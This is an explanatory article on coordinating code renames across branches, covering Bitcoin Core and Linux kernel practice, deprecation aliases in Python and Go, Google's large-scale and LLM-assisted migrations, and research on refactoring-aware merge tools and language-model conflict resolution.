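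A scripted rename is easier to check, but it may still not be worth making. Bitcoin Core's contributing guide says that refactoring "should not be made by new contributors", because it takes experience to understand all the consequences, including the work of rebasing other people's open pull requests. Maintainers may immediately close a refactoring pull request that is trivial or has no clear benefit.

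The guide sets several conditions for the refactorings that remain:

- A pull request should add a feature, fix a bug or refactor code, but not combine them.
- A refactoring must leave behaviour exactly as it was, including any bugs.
- Authors should keep it short and easy to verify, because maintainers try to deal with refactorings quickly.

Merging a rename quickly helps everyone with an open branch. The longer it stays unmerged, the more calls to the old name other people add and the more often its author has to rebase it.

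The project also tolerates inconsistent names. Its *Developer Notes* contain detailed naming rules, such as the prefix `m_` for variables that belong to a class. These are preferences for new code, and contributors don't have to follow them where this would mean changing a lot of existing code. In the notes, the project also asks contributors not to submit changes that only alter the style of old code. The notes describe the code as "not very consistent" after years of different styles.

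This policy spares branch owners merge conflicts from renames that are only a matter of taste, but it leaves readers to cope with several naming styles at once. This is probably hardest for new contributors, because they are least familiar with the old names and the guide asks them not to fix the names themselves.

The policy still allows renames. If about 73% of the 394 scripted diffs were renames, contributors have made roughly 290 in nine years, or one every week or two. They expect each rename to have a reason that justifies the reviewers' time as well as the author's.

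In January 2026, the project added a related rule for all pull requests, which maflcko proposed in *doc: Explain that low-effort pull requests may be closed* (2026). Authors must fully understand and test their changes, and maintainers may close a pull request if they have good reason to doubt this. maflcko thought AI was partly responsible for a rise in careless submissions, but deliberately wrote the rule to apply to everybody.

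### Telling people about conflicts in advance

After a rename, the owner of an open branch may merge `main` and be surprised by conflicts at a function they never meant to change. Bitcoin Core reduces the surprise with a bot that comments on each new pull request with a list of others that conflict with it, and keeps the list up to date.

One such list appears on Bitcoin Core's *scripted-diff: LogPrint -> LogDebug*, which renamed a logging function. The bot found conflicts with at least seven other pull requests. Going by their titles, most weren't about logging. One removed unneeded logic from a cache, for example, and another added an option to wait until a new block arrives. Nearly every part of a program writes log messages, so renaming a logging function can affect people working on almost any feature.

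The list also included another logging rename, which maflcko had opened in March 2024 as *scripted-diff: Use LogInfo over LogPrintf* (2024). It changes 17 files and has a churn of 128, close to the 122 of the larger `get_data` rename. maflcko gave four reasons for it:

- The name `LogPrintf` doesn't show how serious a message is.
- The project's notes already describe it as an outdated second name for `LogInfo`.
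- Reviewers waste time pointing this out to authors.
- Using both names makes the code inconsistent.

The project had already chosen the new name, so nobody needed to argue over taste, and a rename would save the time reviewers were losing to the old one. These are much stronger reasons for a rename than calling the old name "unclear".

The bot notifies people on both sides of a conflict. On *scripted-diff: Log parameter interaction not thrice*, a smaller change to log messages, it listed only one conflict, with maflcko's rename. The smaller change's author could see that a wide rename was coming and decide whether to finish first.

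The bot leaves the merge order to people. It posts a standard message, for example on a 2026 change to Bitcoin Core's wallet, requesting that anyone who considers a pull request important also help review the conflicting ones, starting with the one that should merge first. According to the contributing guide, maintainers generally merge whichever pull request reviewers have already given the most attention. Whoever wrote the other one then has to rebase. This keeps a rename written in an afternoon from forcing a rebase of a large feature that people have spent weeks reviewing.

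A list of textual conflicts misses branches like Chloe's, which Git merges without reporting a conflict. Under *doc: Rebasing, when and when not to do it* (2020), a proposed addition to Bitcoin Core's notes, contributors should still treat a clean merge as a conflict and rebase if the result doesn't build or work. Somebody has to build the merged code to find these cases before they reach `main`.

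### The kernel's daily trial merge

Different maintainers look after different parts of the Linux kernel, such as file systems or graphics, and each keeps a separate version of the code, called a tree. Linus Torvalds merges the finished work from these trees into the official version. Nearly every working day, the kernel's developers do a trial merge of the trees so that they can find conflicts between maintainers' changes weeks before he tries to merge them.

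For this purpose, Stephen Rothwell maintains a combined version called linux-next. In *linux-next: Tree for Dec 1* (2025), he reported merging 408 trees, including 122 that contained only fixes for the current release. Between merges, he built the kernel for three kinds of processor. After the last merge, he ran more builds and started the result in a simulated computer.

The builds should catch a problem like Chloe's if they include the file with the new call. Rothwell merges the trees one at a time, so he also knows which one he added last.

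His reports name the trees that have new problems. On 1 December, for example, one tree had gained several textual conflicts and what Rothwell called a "semantic conflict" with another tree. Three weeks earlier, *linux-next: Tree for Nov 10* (2025) reported a new conflict between the Rust and driver core trees, and the fix for an earlier build failure.

Rothwell creates a new linux-next each time and tells developers not to merge one version into the next. The maintainers' own trees don't change, so the maintainers still have to agree on a lasting solution. The arrangement reduces the trouble caused by discovering a conflict late, but it requires a lot of regular work from Rothwell and a lot of computer time.

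### Renaming between releases

Torvalds accepts new features only during the merge window, a period of about two weeks after each release. For roughly the next two months, he takes mainly fixes, while the maintainers collect new work in their trees for the next window.

The two reports from late 2025 show how much work builds up:

| Date | Commits not yet in Torvalds's version | Files they change |
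|---|---|---|
| 10 November | 6,669 | 7,492 |
| 1 December, with the merge window open | 11,825 | 12,058 |

The number of waiting commits grew by 77% in three weeks. The worst time for a rename across the whole kernel is therefore just before the merge window, when it could conflict with nearly two months of other people's work. Just after the window, most of that work is in the official version, where the rename can update it directly.

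Rothwell also helps keep the period after the window quiet. In December, he asked maintainers to wait until the window closed before adding work for the following release to their linux-next branches. Developers must still adapt the unfinished changes on their own computers themselves.

Teams don't always wait for a window to rename a symbol. Rothwell's December report includes a rename from `INPUT_PROP_HAPTIC_TOUCHPAD` to `INPUT_PROP_PRESSUREPAD` in a tree of fixes for the current release. The report gives no reason, but hurrying can make sense because a rename becomes much harder once people outside the project have started using the old name.

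### Avoiding a flag day

In November 2024, linux-next stopped building after Rothwell merged the Rust tree. The Rust developers had changed a mapping that code in other trees depended on, and some of the necessary renames were still missing. Rust developer Gary Guo suggested finishing the renames in the next cycle and applying the rest of the change afterwards.

Miguel Ojeda, who maintains the Rust tree, agreed in *Re: linux-next: build failure after merge of the rust tree* (2024), because the groundwork could then be merged immediately. He considered three ways to make the final switch.

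The Rust developers could publish a shared branch containing only the change to the mapping, and other maintainers could merge it into their trees. Everyone could then write new code that would still work when the trees were merged. For a rename, this would prevent Chloe's problem, because `get_data` would already be gone from her branch when she wrote the final notices. Git also handles the shared commit well, since it becomes part of the trees' common history. But every maintainer has to merge the branch in time, and the Rust developers can't easily withdraw it once others have built on it.

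Ojeda thought the change would be easier to complete in one go right after the merge window. It would need an exception, because Torvalds mainly takes fixes at that stage and this wasn't purely a fix. The Rust developers would do most of the work, and other people would adapt whatever they hadn't yet submitted.

**Something "fancier" to avoid a flag day.** A flag day is a date when everyone has to switch at once because the old and new versions don't work together. Ojeda hoped they wouldn't need this third option and didn't describe it. One common way to avoid a flag day is to keep both names working for a while, so that each person can switch when it suits them.

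An ordinary cross-file rename is a small flag day for everyone with an open branch. Once the rename of `get_data` merges, Chloe's call is wrong, even if she has no time to fix it that week. In a team of eight, someone can ask her. With 408 trees, it is harder to find everyone who might be in her position, so a shared branch or a predictable date becomes more useful.

### Five shared norms

The two projects organise their work very differently, but their practices have a good deal in common.

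| Norm | Cost it reduces | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| agree on the rename first | work on a rename that the team rejects or soon reverses | the author has to make a case for it, and colleagues have to discuss it |
| put it in a separate commit | time spent looking for real changes among renamed lines | the author has to split up the work |
| choose the date | conflicts with unfinished work | the author waits, and readers live with the old name for longer |
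| provide a script or other recipe | conflicts that people resolve by hand, and calls that they miss | reviewers have to check both the script and its result |
| tell branch owners | time spent working out where a conflict came from | the owners still have to update their branches |

Bitcoin Core mostly writes these norms down as rules and enforces them with automated checks. The kernel's developers rely more on their release cycle and on discussion between maintainers. A small team can get most of the benefit from a message such as "I'm renaming `get_data` on Friday, so please merge what you can before then."

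The earlier model of randomly scattered edits gives a rough idea of how much the date of a rename matters. With five open branches of 30 edits each, a rename with 60 references has a 74% chance of conflicting with at least one. The chance falls to 42% if three of the branches merge first, and to 24% if four do. These figures hold only if nobody starts new work in the same files in the meantime. A team without a regular release cycle may never have such a quiet period unless people agree to hold off on new work for a day.

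## When do teams keep the old name working alongside the new one?

Renaming a symbol in one commit forces everyone to switch at once. A team can avoid this by keeping the old name as an alias until nobody uses it. This takes longer, and in the meantime the program has two names for the same symbol. It makes most sense when the symbol has more users than anyone can coordinate, or when some of them work elsewhere.

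### Four steps for `get_data`

The developer first adds the new name to store.py and leaves the old one alone:

```
import database

def get_data(invoice_id):
    return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)

load_invoice = get_data
```

Next, the developer moves the code under the new name and turns `get_data` into an alias that warns:

```
import warnings
import database

def load_invoice(invoice_id):
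    return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)

def get_data(invoice_id):
    warnings.warn("use load_invoice", DeprecationWarning, stacklevel=2)
    return load_invoice(invoice_id)
```

Programmers call this deprecating the old name. It still works, but new code shouldn't use it. `stacklevel=2` makes the warning show the line that called `get_data`, which is the line that needs changing. Python hides most of these warnings by default, so the team has to turn them on. According to *Deprecating Interfaces*, developers of software for the LSST astronomical survey turn them on in automated tests, where a warning doesn't count as a failure.

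The third step is to move the references over in small batches, perhaps four batches of six files each. In remind.py, the batch changes two lines:

```
-from store import get_data
+from store import load_invoice

-    invoice = get_data(invoice_id)
+    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
```

When a search finds no `get_data` outside store.py and the warnings have stopped, somebody deletes the alias:

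```
import database

def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)
```

The warnings also reveal references that a search can't find, such as `getattr(store, "get_" + kind)`, the next time that code calls the function.

Keeping the old name as an alias makes tests that use fake functions less safe. After a one-commit rename, `patch("store.get_data")` fails immediately because that function no longer exists. With an alias, the patch succeeds, but api.py now calls `load_invoice`, so the test may use the real database without warning.

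### Three open branches

Chloe, Anna and Grace have the same open branches as before. The result of merging `main` depends on how far the rename has got:

| Latest step in `main` | Chloe adds a call in remind.py | Anna edits a call in remind.py | Grace edits unrelated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| the alias | works, with a warning | works, with a warning | works |
| a batch without remind.py | works, with a warning | works, with a warning | works |
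| the batch with remind.py | clean merge, but the file no longer imports `get_data` | conflict | works |
| deletion of the alias | fails unless she has changed the name | works once she has resolved the conflict | works |

With the alias in place, Chloe's call to `get_data` still works, and she can change it any time before the last step. In Python, however, the call also needs the old name to be imported in remind.py. Once a batch has replaced that import, her call fails with a `NameError`, just as it would after a one-commit rename. The developer can prevent this by importing both names until the end, or by not updating remind.py until Chloe has merged. The problem wouldn't arise if she had put her function in a new file with its own import.

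The alias doesn't prevent a conflict for Anna, because she and the developer still change the same line. But only one batch conflicts with her work, and the developer can send it after her branch has merged. That batch then updates her line along with the others, without a conflict.

Small batches reduce the risk only for branches that are open briefly. In the earlier model, a branch with 30 scattered edits has a 24% chance of a textual conflict with the whole rename, and about a 7% chance of a conflict with one batch of 15 references. If the branch stays open through all four batches, the chance is again 24%, and its owner may have to resolve conflicts on several days.

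### Gradual code repair in Go

Russ Cox, who was one of the lead developers of Google's Go programming language, calls this approach gradual code repair in his 2016 article *Codebase Refactoring (with help from Go)*. He acknowledges that one big commit is simpler to think about, since nobody has to plan a transition from the old name to the new. But big commits are hard to prepare and review, and they can break the program if another developer has meanwhile added a call like Chloe's.

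Renaming a symbol takes more work when more code uses it. When Go's developers moved `io.ByteBuffer` to `bytes.Buffer` in 2009, they had to move two files and repair 43 others in a codebase of only 250 files. Cox writes that at Google the repairs could be well over 1,000 times larger than the original change. In the Go case, a tool in a different repository still generated code that used the old name, so the developers left a small stand-in under that name and deleted it later.

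For a gradual repair to work, the two names must be interchangeable, so that a developer can switch one reference without affecting the rest. In 2016, Go allowed this for constants, functions and nearly all variables, but not for types. A declaration such as `type OldName NewName` created a separate type with the same contents, and the compiler wouldn't accept one where it expected the other. When the developers of Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, moved the type `IntOrString`, they had to update all the code that used it at once or break it. Go's developers had faced the same problem with `os.Error` in 2011, and temporarily changed the compiler to get around it.

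In *Proposal*, Cox and Griesemer (2016) suggested adding an equals sign to Go's type declarations, so that `type OldName = NewName` makes both names mean exactly the same type. Go 1.9 added this feature in August 2017, and the release announcement described it as "a feature created to support gradual code repair" (quoted in ADTmag, 2017).

Aliases are also useful between projects. Suppose a program uses two libraries that both depend on a third, and one still needs an old name from that third library while the other already needs the new name. If the third library removes the old name in the same release that introduces the new one, no release works with both dependents, so at least one release has to include both names.

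Go has since automated the third step. Donovan (2026), in *//go:fix inline and the source-level inliner*, explains that the author of a deprecated function can mark it with a special comment. In a Go version of the billing program, it would look like this:

```
// Deprecated: use LoadInvoice.
//go:fix inline
func GetData(id int) Invoice {
    return LoadInvoice(id)
}
```

The command `go fix` then replaces each call to `GetData` with the contents of the function, which is a call to `LoadInvoice`. Chloe could run it on her own branch to update her new calls. Google has used the tool to prepare more than 18,000 changes to its code, and has used similar tools for Java, Kotlin and C++ to remove millions of calls to deprecated functions.

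### Google's large-scale changes

Most of Google's code is in one repository, where a popular symbol can have hundreds of thousands of references. Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of the 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google*, describes how the company changes them all in four phases:

1. The author writes a short document with the reason for the change, its likely size and answers to questions that reviewers might ask. About a dozen experienced engineers discuss it.
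2. A program generates the edits, so the author can run it again when files conflict or somebody adds a new use of the old name.
3. A tool called Rosie splits the edits into pieces according to who owns the code. It runs every test that depends on the changed files, sends each piece to a suitable owner, and adds other reviewers if the owner doesn't respond. It commits each piece separately after approval.
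4. During later code reviews, another tool flags any new use of the old name.

The team responsible for the symbol does most of the work of renaming it. Wright argues that this takes less effort than asking every other team to learn about the change and update its own code. Other teams also have little reason to hurry, since each gains only a small part of the benefit. Code owners can question the part of the change that affects them, but they can't veto the whole change.

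Reviewers often approve the pieces after only a quick look. For mechanical changes, Google therefore prefers one expert who can approve edits anywhere in the repository. The expert uses tools that check the edits against the expected pattern and flag the unusual ones to read.

Wright says the approval process became necessary once tools had made edits easy, because a single engineer could then create work for reviewers across the company. A smaller team with coding agents can have the same problem. Google's committee has occasionally refused very low-value changes, such as switching between British and American spelling.

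Code owners seem to resist such changes less as they gain experience of them. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, studied 38,156 commits that prepared Google's software for a new type of processor. Rosie generated 31,984 of them. Owners refused the change for 5% of the first 300 or so packages and for 0.6% of the next 600. After that, Google approved the commits centrally, and there were no refusals. Most of these commits edited build and configuration files, often by a single line, so owners might object more to a new name they have to read every day.

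### AI in Google's migrations

Google now uses language models for code changes that are too varied for a fixed rule. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team moved 5,359 files to a newer version of a testing library in three months. The team committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the team limited the number of changes it generated each week.

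In another project, the same researchers replaced a Java date and time library, working only in directories where reviewers were available. Where new code met old code, they added conversion functions, which serve a similar purpose to aliases. They instructed the model never to rename functions.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that enlarged the number fields used for identifiers. A system searched for remaining references each night, and the work continued until none were left. An LLM generated 74% of the 595 changes. The three developers involved estimated that they spent half as much time as on earlier manual migrations, one of which had taken about two years.

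*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that moves machine-learning models from one software framework to another. The system divides each job into small steps and requires the code to build after every step. The paper reports that the system made the work 6.4 to 8 times faster.

None of these projects was a rename, and a plain rename seldom needs a language model to write the edits. People still have to review it, though, and review was the bottleneck in the testing-library project.

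### Confusing names and stalled migrations

With two names in the code, a newcomer may wonder whether `get_data` and `load_invoice` do different things. Anyone who opens store.py can learn from a deprecation notice that they don't, but people who only see a call won't read it. Programmers also copy existing code, so they will keep adding calls to the old name as long as some remain. Wright gives this as one reason migrations rarely finish when each team migrates on its own schedule.

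Leaving a rename half finished can be worse than not starting it. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues write that unfinished migrations slow teams down and confuse new developers with obsolete patterns. In the "Deprecation" chapter of the same book as Wright's, Google warns that a poorly handled deprecation may cause more trouble than leaving the old system alone.

Some projects set a deadline for removing the old name. Chromium's *Deprecation policy* allows about a month for small changes and three months for larger ones, and recommends putting one person in charge. At LSST, a later release cannot go out until the deprecated name is deleted. For example, a name deprecated in version 17.2.3 must stay until 18.0 is out and be gone before 19.0.

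A library with outside users may never remove the old name. Go's compatibility promise means that `ioutil.ReadFile`, deprecated in favour of `os.ReadFile`, will stay in the standard library for good. Keeping it is reasonable because removing it would break other people's programs. The billing program has no outside users, so its team would gain nothing from a permanent alias.

### Names that are hard to alias

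An alias for a function is easy to keep because both names run the same code. Renaming a database column from `amount` to `total` is harder because each column holds its own copy of the data. The team usually has to add the new column, write every change to both, copy the old values across, switch all readers to the new column and only then delete the old one. If a program writes only to `amount` during that time, the copies no longer match. For programs that only read the data, a database view can supply the second name without a copy.

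Saved files and messages keep the old field name even after all the code uses the new one, so the program may have to accept both names for years. Protocol buffers, Google's data format, partly avoid this because their binary form identifies fields by number, but renaming a field still affects data saved as JSON, which uses the names.

Methods that a subclass overrides can go wrong without any error:

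```
class Store:
    def load_invoice(self, invoice_id):
        return database.find("invoices", invoice_id)

    def get_data(self, invoice_id):
        return self.load_invoice(invoice_id)

class ArchiveStore(Store):
    def get_data(self, invoice_id):
        return database.find("archive", invoice_id)
```

`ArchiveStore`, a subclass of `Store` written before the rename, overrides only the old method name, `get_data`. When a caller switches to `load_invoice`, Python runs the version in `Store` and searches the current invoices instead of the archive. Making `load_invoice` call `get_data` would fix this case, but old calls would then miss any subclass that overrides only `load_invoice`. It is safer to rename the method and all its overrides in one commit and use the alias only for callers. An override on an open branch would still need a separate check.

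Even with a type alias, switching to the new name can break Go code. A Go struct can include another type without naming the field, and the field then takes that type's name as written. Changing the type's name there also renames the field, which breaks any code that uses the field's old name.

### When one commit is better

Renaming `get_data` gradually would take about six pull requests: one for the alias, four for the batches and one for the deletion. That is hard to justify for a function with six references, or for one whose users all sit in the same room. Wright notes that a small company may be able to change every file over a weekend, when nobody else is working. A single commit also suits a symbol that is hard to alias, if all the code that uses it is in one repository.

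One possible compromise is to follow the `io.ByteBuffer` change, which updated all visible references in one commit and left the old name working for the rest. For the billing program, this would mean one ordinary rename, an alias of a few lines and a date for deleting the alias. Anna would still have her conflict, but Chloe's call would keep working if remind.py imported both names until that date. The team would review two pull requests instead of six.

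## Can merge tools or AI resolve rename conflicts automatically?

They can resolve some rename conflicts. Researchers have built merge tools that recognise a rename and can repair calls like Chloe's, but these tools are experimental and work only on Java. Language models can write a resolution for a conflict that Git reports, although there seems to be no published test of how well they handle renames. Two less common systems, Darcs and Unison, avoid most of these problems by storing renames or names differently from Git.

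### Undoing the rename before the merge

A refactoring-aware merge treats a rename as one operation instead of a set of edited lines. Dig and colleagues built a tool of this kind, MolhadoRef, in 2008. Ellis and colleagues later adapted the idea to Git in a tool called RefMerge, which works in five steps:

1. Find the renames and other refactorings on each branch since the common ancestor.
2. Undo them on both branches.
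3. Let Git merge the two resulting versions.
4. Compare the refactorings from the two branches and set aside any that contradict each other.
5. Apply the rest to the merged code.

The same method would work on Anna's conflict in remind.py, where the call changes as follows:

| Stage | On `main` | On Anna's branch |
|---|---|---|
| common ancestor | `get_data(invoice_id)` | `get_data(invoice_id)` |
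| before the merge | `load_invoice(invoice_id)` | `get_data(int(invoice_id))` |
| rename undone | `get_data(invoice_id)` | `get_data(int(invoice_id))` |

| Stage | In the merged code |
|---|---|
| text merged | `get_data(int(invoice_id))` |
| rename applied again | `load_invoice(int(invoice_id))` |

Once the tool has undone the rename, the line on `main` is the same as in the common ancestor. Only Anna's side differs, so Git takes her version without a conflict. The last step produces the line she would otherwise have had to write by hand. Ben's conflict disappears too, because the line above his no longer differs from the ancestor.

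MolhadoRef undoes a rename by making a new rename in the opposite direction. If someone on `main` has since added another call to `load_invoice`, that call stays where it is and temporarily becomes `get_data`. Undo in an editor usually restores the old text at the places the editor changed, so it first has to undo everything that came later.

The last step repairs Chloe's call the same way. By then, the merged code includes her final notices, so the tool finds her call to `get_data` and updates it with the others.

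Sometimes the old name is already in use. Suppose someone on `main` has added a function called `get_data` that downloads exchange rates. Renaming `load_invoice` back to `get_data` would give two functions the same name, so MolhadoRef would first give the newer function a temporary name, then restore its original name at the end. If a tool can't undo a refactoring, it merges those changes as ordinary text.

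The two tools also find renames differently. MolhadoRef mainly uses the Eclipse editor's log of refactoring commands. An agent that renames by replacing text would leave nothing in that log. RefMerge runs RefactoringMiner on each commit in the Git history, so it can find a rename however it was made, provided RefactoringMiner recognises it.

### When the changes contradict each other

Some pairs of renames can't both go into the merged program. If one branch renames *a* to *b* and the other renames *c* to *d*, the renames conflict when

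- *a* = *c* and *b* ≠ *d*, so one symbol gets two new names
- *a* ≠ *c* and *b* = *d*, so two symbols in the same class get one new name.

RefMerge also checks whether two renamed methods would accidentally override each other or end up in the same class with the same name but different parameters.

David's branch is an example of the first kind. After the second step, both sides use `get_data` everywhere, so his conflicts at 61 lines become a single disagreement about a name. He and his colleagues still have to choose one, but nobody has to edit 25 files by hand. They can also keep `get_data` for now and finish the merge because, as Dig and colleagues point out, leaving out a refactoring doesn't change what the program does.

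Hugo's duplicate `load_invoice` is harder to catch because he added a function rather than renaming one. MolhadoRef compares renames with newly added methods, so it can detect this kind of clash and prompt the user for another name. The check Ellis and colleagues describe for RefMerge compares refactorings on one branch with those on the other. Adding a function isn't a refactoring, so RefMerge might miss the clash.

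### Why 97% became 25%

MolhadoRef's developers got its best-known result by testing it on a single project, three weeks of their own work on MolhadoRef. Ellis and colleagues report that it reduced merge conflicts by 97% in that test.

Dig and colleagues also ran an experiment in which five graduate students added one feature to a program and five added another, without knowing that the researchers would merge their code. The researchers set up the experiment because they doubted that real projects would contain suitable merges, since developers knew that refactoring caused conflicts and often asked colleagues to check in their work before a refactoring began.

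Ellis and colleagues found 2,001 merges in 20 open-source Java projects where Git had reported a conflict that involved a refactoring. They ran RefMerge on all of them, along with IntelliMerge, an existing tool that uses a different method.

IntelliMerge turns each version of the program into a graph of elements such as classes and methods, then matches the elements across versions using a set of rules and a similarity score. If `load_invoice` is similar enough to the old `get_data`, IntelliMerge treats them as the same function and combines the changes from both branches.

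| Result, compared with Git | RefMerge | IntelliMerge |
|---|---|---|
| resolved every conflict | 122 merges (6%) | 70 (3%) |
| resolved or reduced the conflicts | 497 (25%) | 478 (24%) |
| increased the number of conflicting lines | 214 (11%) | 597 (30%) |
| didn't finish within 15 minutes | 382 (19%) | 907 (45%) |

The second row includes the first. When RefMerge made a merge worse, it typically added 14% more conflicting lines, compared with 169% for IntelliMerge. RefMerge left the conflicts unchanged in another 45% of the merges.

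The 97% is a share of conflicts, while the 25% is a share of merges that improved at all. The later test was also much harder. MolhadoRef had a log of its developers' refactorings, whereas RefMerge had to detect them from the Git history. RefMerge's 20 test projects included some with few conflicts and some with many, and none belonged to the researchers. Ellis and colleagues also included merges where some of the conflicts came from other edits or from refactorings that RefMerge doesn't support.

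Only 453 of the merges had no other kind of conflict. RefMerge completely resolved 27% of those and IntelliMerge 8%. The 27% figure is probably a better guide than 6% for a team whose only conflicts come from a rename, although these merges include every kind of refactoring.

Very large merges also lowered the results. The merges that RefMerge couldn't finish had a median of 1,236 changed files, compared with 150 for those that both tools finished. One project, the database Cassandra, accounted for 46% of all merges and 342 of RefMerge's 382 timeouts. A team that merges smaller branches should have fewer timeouts. Finishing more merges might not help IntelliMerge much, since it made 55% of the merges it finished worse and improved 44%.

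The sample may also underestimate how useful RefMerge is for cross-file renames. Ellis and colleagues selected the merges using Mahmoudi and colleagues' method, which misses conflicts at calls in other files. The sample would therefore exclude a merge whose only conflict was like Anna's, even though undoing the rename resolves her conflict completely.

### What happened to the renames

Ellis and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for renames. Their closest evidence comes from 50 merges that one of them examined by hand, spending about an hour on each.

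| Conflict blocks in the 50 merges | Git | RefMerge | IntelliMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported | 433 | 379 | 866 |
| needed a person to decide | 190 | 191 | 159 |
| unnecessary | 243 | 188 | 707 |
| real conflicts that the tool missed | 5 | 0 | 71 |

RefMerge reported 14 unnecessary conflicts because it failed to undo refactorings it was supposed to support. Nine of the 14 involved method renames. Ellis and colleagues traced these failures mainly to bugs in RefMerge's code, which they planned to fix. Undoing a rename is simple in principle, so the failures don't count much against the approach.

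When RefMerge undoes a move, it puts the method or field back in the right class but sometimes in the wrong position, which can create a new conflict. A plain rename shouldn't have this problem because the symbol stays where it is. But RefMerge relies on the IntelliJ editor's refactoring functions, which sometimes rewrote import lines unrelated to the original conflict. This caused five more unnecessary conflicts in the sample.

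A merge in ProjectE, a game add-on, shows how much can go wrong with a rename. One branch renamed the class `TableInv` to `Inventory` and a field from `table` to `inventory`. It also renamed the class that used them and its file. The other branch added a parameter to two `TableInv` methods and updated the calls to them in the file that the first branch renamed.

Git didn't detect that the file had been renamed, so it reported that one branch had deleted the file while the other had changed it. The calls in the new file lacked the added argument, so the merged program wouldn't compile. RefMerge gave the correct result. IntelliMerge deleted both classes, leaving neither the old files nor the renamed ones.

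IntelliMerge often deleted whole classes after a class rename. A developer would much rather have a conflict, because Git marks the place that needs attention. Its similarity score causes other mistakes too. In one merge, IntelliMerge wrongly matched two short methods and replaced `getAuthToken` with `getCurrVelocity`, from an unrelated class.

### Telling harmless renames from real interference

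Some tools look for semantic conflicts in code that has merged cleanly. They trace how values move through the program and warn the team when a value passes between lines that different branches changed. A rename can cause a false alarm. For example, if the agent renames the call to `get_data` in a function while Grace changes how the same function rounds amounts, the tool may warn about the two changes even though the new name doesn't affect the amounts.

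*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for such warnings. The filter uses RefactoringMiner and a second detection tool to find the refactorings on each branch. It drops a warning if all the changes that one branch contributed to it are refactorings.

They first tested it on 99 Java merges for which they already knew whether the changes interfered with each other:

| | Without RefFilter | With RefFilter |
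|---|---|---|
| false warnings | 32 | 22 |
| correct warnings | 15 | 14 |
| real cases without a warning | 13 | 14 |

The filter removed nearly a third of the false warnings, along with one correct one. Only 14 of the remaining 36 warnings were correct, and the tool still missed half of the real cases, so a team couldn't rely on it instead of tests.

In a second test, on 1,087 merges, the original tool warned about 425 and RefFilter discarded 91 of these warnings. Lira and colleagues checked the discarded warnings by hand and agreed with RefFilter on 68. Most of the mistakes involved a change to a variable's type, which the detection tools had wrongly treated as harmless. RefFilter may therefore be more accurate for renames, but the researchers don't report results for renames separately.

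RefFilter's rule assumes that a refactoring on one branch can't interfere with the other, but a rename can. On the agent's branch, renaming `get_data` to `load_invoice` doesn't change what the code does. After the merge with Hugo's branch, however, invoices come from the archive. If the original tool warned about this, RefFilter could drop the warning because the agent had only renamed a function. The team would still need a separate check for duplicate names.

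### Language models that resolve conflicts

A language model can also resolve a conflict by reading both versions and writing the merged lines. In Anna's conflict, one side changed the function's name and the other changed its argument, so the merged line needs both changes. But the function is defined in store.py, so a model given only the conflict in remind.py has no way to check which name is current.

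Such tools usually give the model some lines directly above and below the conflict. *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to choose more useful context. It builds a graph of links between pieces of code, such as between a call and the function it calls, including links between changed files. Starting from the conflict, it follows these links for a few steps and gives the model the changed code it finds. A rename changes the file with the declaration, so Rover should be able to connect Anna's call to the new name in store.py.

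The researchers tested Rover on conflicts from 8,284 pairs of commits in C, Java and Python projects. They compared each result with the developers' resolution, using three similarity measures scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Characters | Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeGen, a model trained to resolve conflicts, with 5 neighbouring lines | 57.9 | 65.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, a general model, with 20 neighbouring lines | 60.1 | 69.0 | 80.2 |
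| Qwen3-30B with Rover | 68.1 | 76.2 | 88.0 |

Better context clearly helped Qwen3-30B, but a resolution can be similar to the correct one and still be wrong, especially for a rename. Suppose the model resolves Anna's conflict with `invoice = get_data(int(invoice_id))` when the right answer is `invoice = load_invoice(int(invoice_id))`. The model's line fails as soon as Python runs it, but it is about 72% similar to the correct line by the usual formula, because changing one into the other takes 11 single-character edits and the correct line has 39 characters.

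Zhang and colleagues examined 300 of Rover's resolutions. A program checked the syntax, and the researchers then judged whether the code did the same thing as the developers' version. They accepted 78% of the resolutions with high similarity, 59% of those with medium similarity and 2% of those with low similarity.

These acceptance rates are probably too high. The model attempted each conflict ten times, and the researchers examined only the attempt closest to the developers' answer. A team resolving a new conflict has no such answer to help it choose among ten attempts. The researchers also took 100 examples from each similarity group, so averaging the three rates doesn't give an overall success rate. They didn't run any unit tests or report separate results for renames.

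More context can also make the results worse. In one example from Python's own source code, Rover followed more links and added many calls to the conflicting method. Most were irrelevant, and the resolution became less similar to the developers' version. A symbol with 600 references could cause the same problem, because one call is usually enough to show the new name. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, Rover lowered overall scores because the model sometimes tried to resolve the context instead of the conflict.

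### Have coding agents been tested on rename conflicts?

There appears to be no published test of how well coding agents resolve conflicts caused by renames. Zhang and colleagues criticise agents for searching a project unpredictably and at high cost, but they didn't include an agent in their comparison. Their models are also much smaller than the ones people now use for programming, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

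Unlike a model that sees only the conflict and its context, an agent can look up the commit that made the rename, search for other uses of both names, run a type checker and try again if the tests fail. That would probably be enough to resolve Anna's conflict. For David's, the agent could apply the same rename to his branch and then merge again.

The greater risk is where Git reports no conflict. Rover leaves out groups of changed code that don't contain a conflict, so it wouldn't repair Chloe's call in an otherwise clean merge. An agent that only removes conflict markers would also miss it. A useful test would include merges that look successful but contain broken calls or duplicate names, and would count an agent's work as correct only if the whole merged program worked.

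### Several agents in one document

Another way to remove textual conflicts is to do without branches and let everyone edit the same document at once. Some shared editors do this with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing data so that every copy ends up the same even if people edit it at the same time.

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) let up to five agents write small web programs this way. He ran each of six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with the work done in sequence, for 600 runs in total. No one had to resolve a textual conflict in any run.

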